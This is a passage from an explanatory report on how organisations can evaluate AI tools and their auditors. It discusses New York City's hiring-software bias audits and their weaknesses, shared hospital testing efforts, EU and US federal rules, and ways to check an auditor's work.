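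This contract needs less checking than a full test, because someone has to look up pay records for only the 128 flagged claims, which takes about 32 hours. But $2,400 of the $3,300 would pay for corrections the office would have made anyway, since its clerks found 24 of the same 33 wrong claims without the tool. To pay only for the improvement, the office would have to hide the flags on a random half of claims and compare the two halves.

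Payment by results also requires someone to count the results. A seller that counts them is evaluating its own product, while an office that counts them takes on much of the evaluation it hoped to avoid. The arrangement suits outcomes that are quick and observable, which rules out most dropout warnings and bail scores.

In the laboratory markets described earlier, making sellers liable for inadequate work helped buyers more than competition did. That is a reason to try contracts with liability terms, but it isn't direct evidence about software. Small buyers don't have to draft the terms from scratch, because the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) contains sample contract language and questions to ask sellers, written for healthcare organisations.

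### Audits of hiring software in New York

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require audits of commercial hiring software for bias. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on software to score or select applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race:

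impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

These audits measure differences between groups, not whether the software picks people who can do the job, which most buyers also want to know. Software that chose applicants at random would tend to get a nearly perfect result.

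The law's measure can also miss differences between groups. If the software gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above it. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and they are all men, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that problems like this make the measure unreliable for detecting bias, and they show the same failure in data from a real recruitment tool.

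Few employers have published audit reports or the required notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the students' findings, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software's output outweighs every other factor or overrules a human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software meets that test. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

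The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that employers had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a reason to withhold bad results, which could help rejected applicants sue them. Wright and colleagues can't prove that this explains the high ratios, but their data are consistent with it.

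In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These came from 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted.

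The audits often contained little information about the employer that published them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an audit may include few or none of the publishing employer's own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to repeat some of the same results. About 16 per cent of reports used artificial test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such audits may be unrelated to what the software does in practice.

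Missing data also made many results uncertain. In 83 per cent of audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Let *s* be the number of people in a group whom the software selected, *n* the number known to be in the group, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

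The software selected 40 of the 100 women. If 30 applicants of unknown sex are also counted as women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 31 to 54 per cent, depending on how many of them were selected. With the men's rate held at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.08, although the reported ratio is 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that counting the unknown applicants this way is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

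Companies still drew strong conclusions. One seller wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was not influenced by any bias. One auditor gave software a "pass" even when data on the sex or race of most applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a "fail".

The city also did little to check the auditors. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York State. The city department responsible for the law had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's own technology office. It relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made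 to the city's helpline never reached the department.

The law firm DLA Piper advises employers on the law, so it gains if they expect stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes similar findings, but it comes from a consulting firm that sells these audits and would also gain. Still, the department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, which suggests that the criticism was largely fair. The city is no stricter with itself, since it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

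### Shared testing for small hospitals

Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Paying one laboratory to test a tool for all of them looks much cheaper than having each hospital test it alone. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, tried to set up a national network of such laboratories.

After 16 months of work, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) certified its first laboratory, which used data from medical schools in New York and Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the laboratory would test tools on a nationally representative set of patients but could not test them on a particular hospital's own patients. According to CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, a tool's developer approved the standards that the performance report had to meet, and publishing the results was optional, so a hospital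 might never have learned that a tool had done badly.

CHAI has since scrapped the laboratories, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Republican members of Congress had objected to the role of large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft in the coalition, and to the government's involvement with it.

A national test would have been useful mainly for ruling tools out, because a tool that does badly on a broad national sample is unlikely to do well at any given hospital. Tools that do well on the test would still need a local check, since base rates and false alarm rates can differ a lot between hospitals, as they did for Epic's sepsis tool.

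Most current programmes give small institutions guidance or training and leave the testing to them. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance that covers local validation and monitoring. Hospitals can adapt it to their resources, and certification is planned to follow (HIT Consultant, 2025). *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) warns that following the guidance will plausibly require substantial new investment, including executives with AI expertise and continuous measurement of errors. Healthcare Dive reports that CHAI is also planning a curriculum for community health centres.

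One such centre, in Minneapolis, joined a network that helps clinics adopt AI. When its plan to use a predictive tool was delayed, it worked instead on how to evaluate and track future tools, according to CUHCC's *Beyond the Hype*. That work may save the centre from a bad purchase, but its experience doesn't show whether shared support makes a tool work better.

Twelve American health systems are jointly testing diagnostic AI with Aidoc, which sells it, so the project won't compare competing products. ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* reports that the first results are expected in 2027. Those results will help a small hospital only if the group publishes its methods and the hospital's patients resemble those of the twelve systems.

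Hospitals could avoid much of this problem by sharing a statistical team that tests the AI at each hospital separately. The team would write the test plan, set up the silent run and calculate each hospital's results. Local staff would still have to establish who had sepsis. This would cost more than a single national test, but each hospital would learn how the AI performs on its own wards.

### What the law requires

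The European Union's AI Act will require sellers of high-risk systems to assess whether the systems meet its standards before putting them on the market. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act lets sellers assess most hiring and benefits tools themselves. A buyer who sees a declaration of conformity will therefore often be relying on the seller's own assessment, though the seller will face penalties if the declaration is false.

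American federal agencies have to do more of the checking themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in 2025, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. If an agency can't inspect the software, it can feed in test cases and look at the answers, much as the benefits office did. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, directs agencies to secure contract terms that let them evaluate a tool's performance over time.

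These rules should give federal agencies better evidence, but the gaps in the tax agency's test records show that practice can fall far short of them. The rules also don't bind county courts or private hospitals. Rural Health Information Hub's *Rural Health News by Topic* lists a new executive order on AI from October 2026, so the rules may change.

From 2028, Illinois will require audits of large AI developers' safety practices. A buyer could easily mistake these for tests of the tools it buys. A developer might do well in an audit because it guards its language model against theft and tests whether the model could help someone make a weapon, yet a hospital's discharge summaries written with that model could still leave out patients' allergies.

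### Who checks the auditor?

A buyer that can't judge a tool may be no better at judging an auditor. If it hires another expert to assess the auditor, it has to judge that expert too, and so on. This partly happened in New York, where employers relied on auditors, the city relied on its own staff to review the audits, and the staff's mistakes came to light only because the comptroller checked their work.

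Auditors' concern for their reputations, the usual reason given for trusting them, works if bad audits eventually become public, as they do when a company with clean accounts goes bankrupt. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects good applicants, nothing similar exposes the error, because the employer never sees how they would have done. An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays may then get more work by being known as lenient. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both outside auditors and the firms they inspected. Having a regulator choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund would weaken the incentive to be lenient, though it wouldn't make them more competent.

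Making auditors legally liable has a similar weakness, because people don't sue over mistakes that nobody has noticed. The threat of lawsuits can even lead people to hide mistakes, as it may have done in New York, where an employer that published an unfavourable audit could face claims. A law could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to send every result to the regulator, so that employers couldn't withhold the unfavourable ones.

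Published methods allow outsiders to check the work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, sets out criteria for audits under the New York law that cover the company's governance and risk assessment as well as impact ratios. But an auditor can carefully apply a published method to data from a different employer, and the method itself may be poor, as the measure based on the median is. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the New York rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Publication has worked best when someone competent read the results. Gerchick and colleagues, for example, were able to find the faults in the reports only because the reports were published.

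Accreditation lets one competent body assess auditors for thousands of buyers. Each buyer still has to decide whether to trust that body, but only once, and can ask whether it has ever rejected an auditor. An accreditor that inspects only qualifications and paperwork would have missed most of the faults in the New York audits. A register such as California's for AI auditors can help a buyer find an auditor or report a bad one, but being listed does not show that an auditor is competent.

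A buyer could also hire two auditors. As with two tools, their agreement adds little if they make the same mistakes, which is likely if both rely on the same file of results from the seller. Disagreement is more informative. If one auditor finds one problem and the other finds 17, even a novice can see that they can't both have the right count. The buyer still won't know who is right, but has a reason to ask both auditors to go through the disputed cases.

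The buyer can also test the auditor. The benefits office could slip 20 old claims with proven undeclared earnings into the sample and see how many the auditor identifies. It could also hand over randomly chosen flags as if they came from the tool, and refuse to pay if the auditor reports favourably on them. The office needs no technical knowledge for this, only a few cases with known answers, so it can check the auditor itself instead of relying on another auditor. But these tests measure only how carefully the auditor works. A New York auditor could pass all of them and still be unable to tell an employer whether its software picks people who can do the job, because the law doesn't require the audit to measure that.
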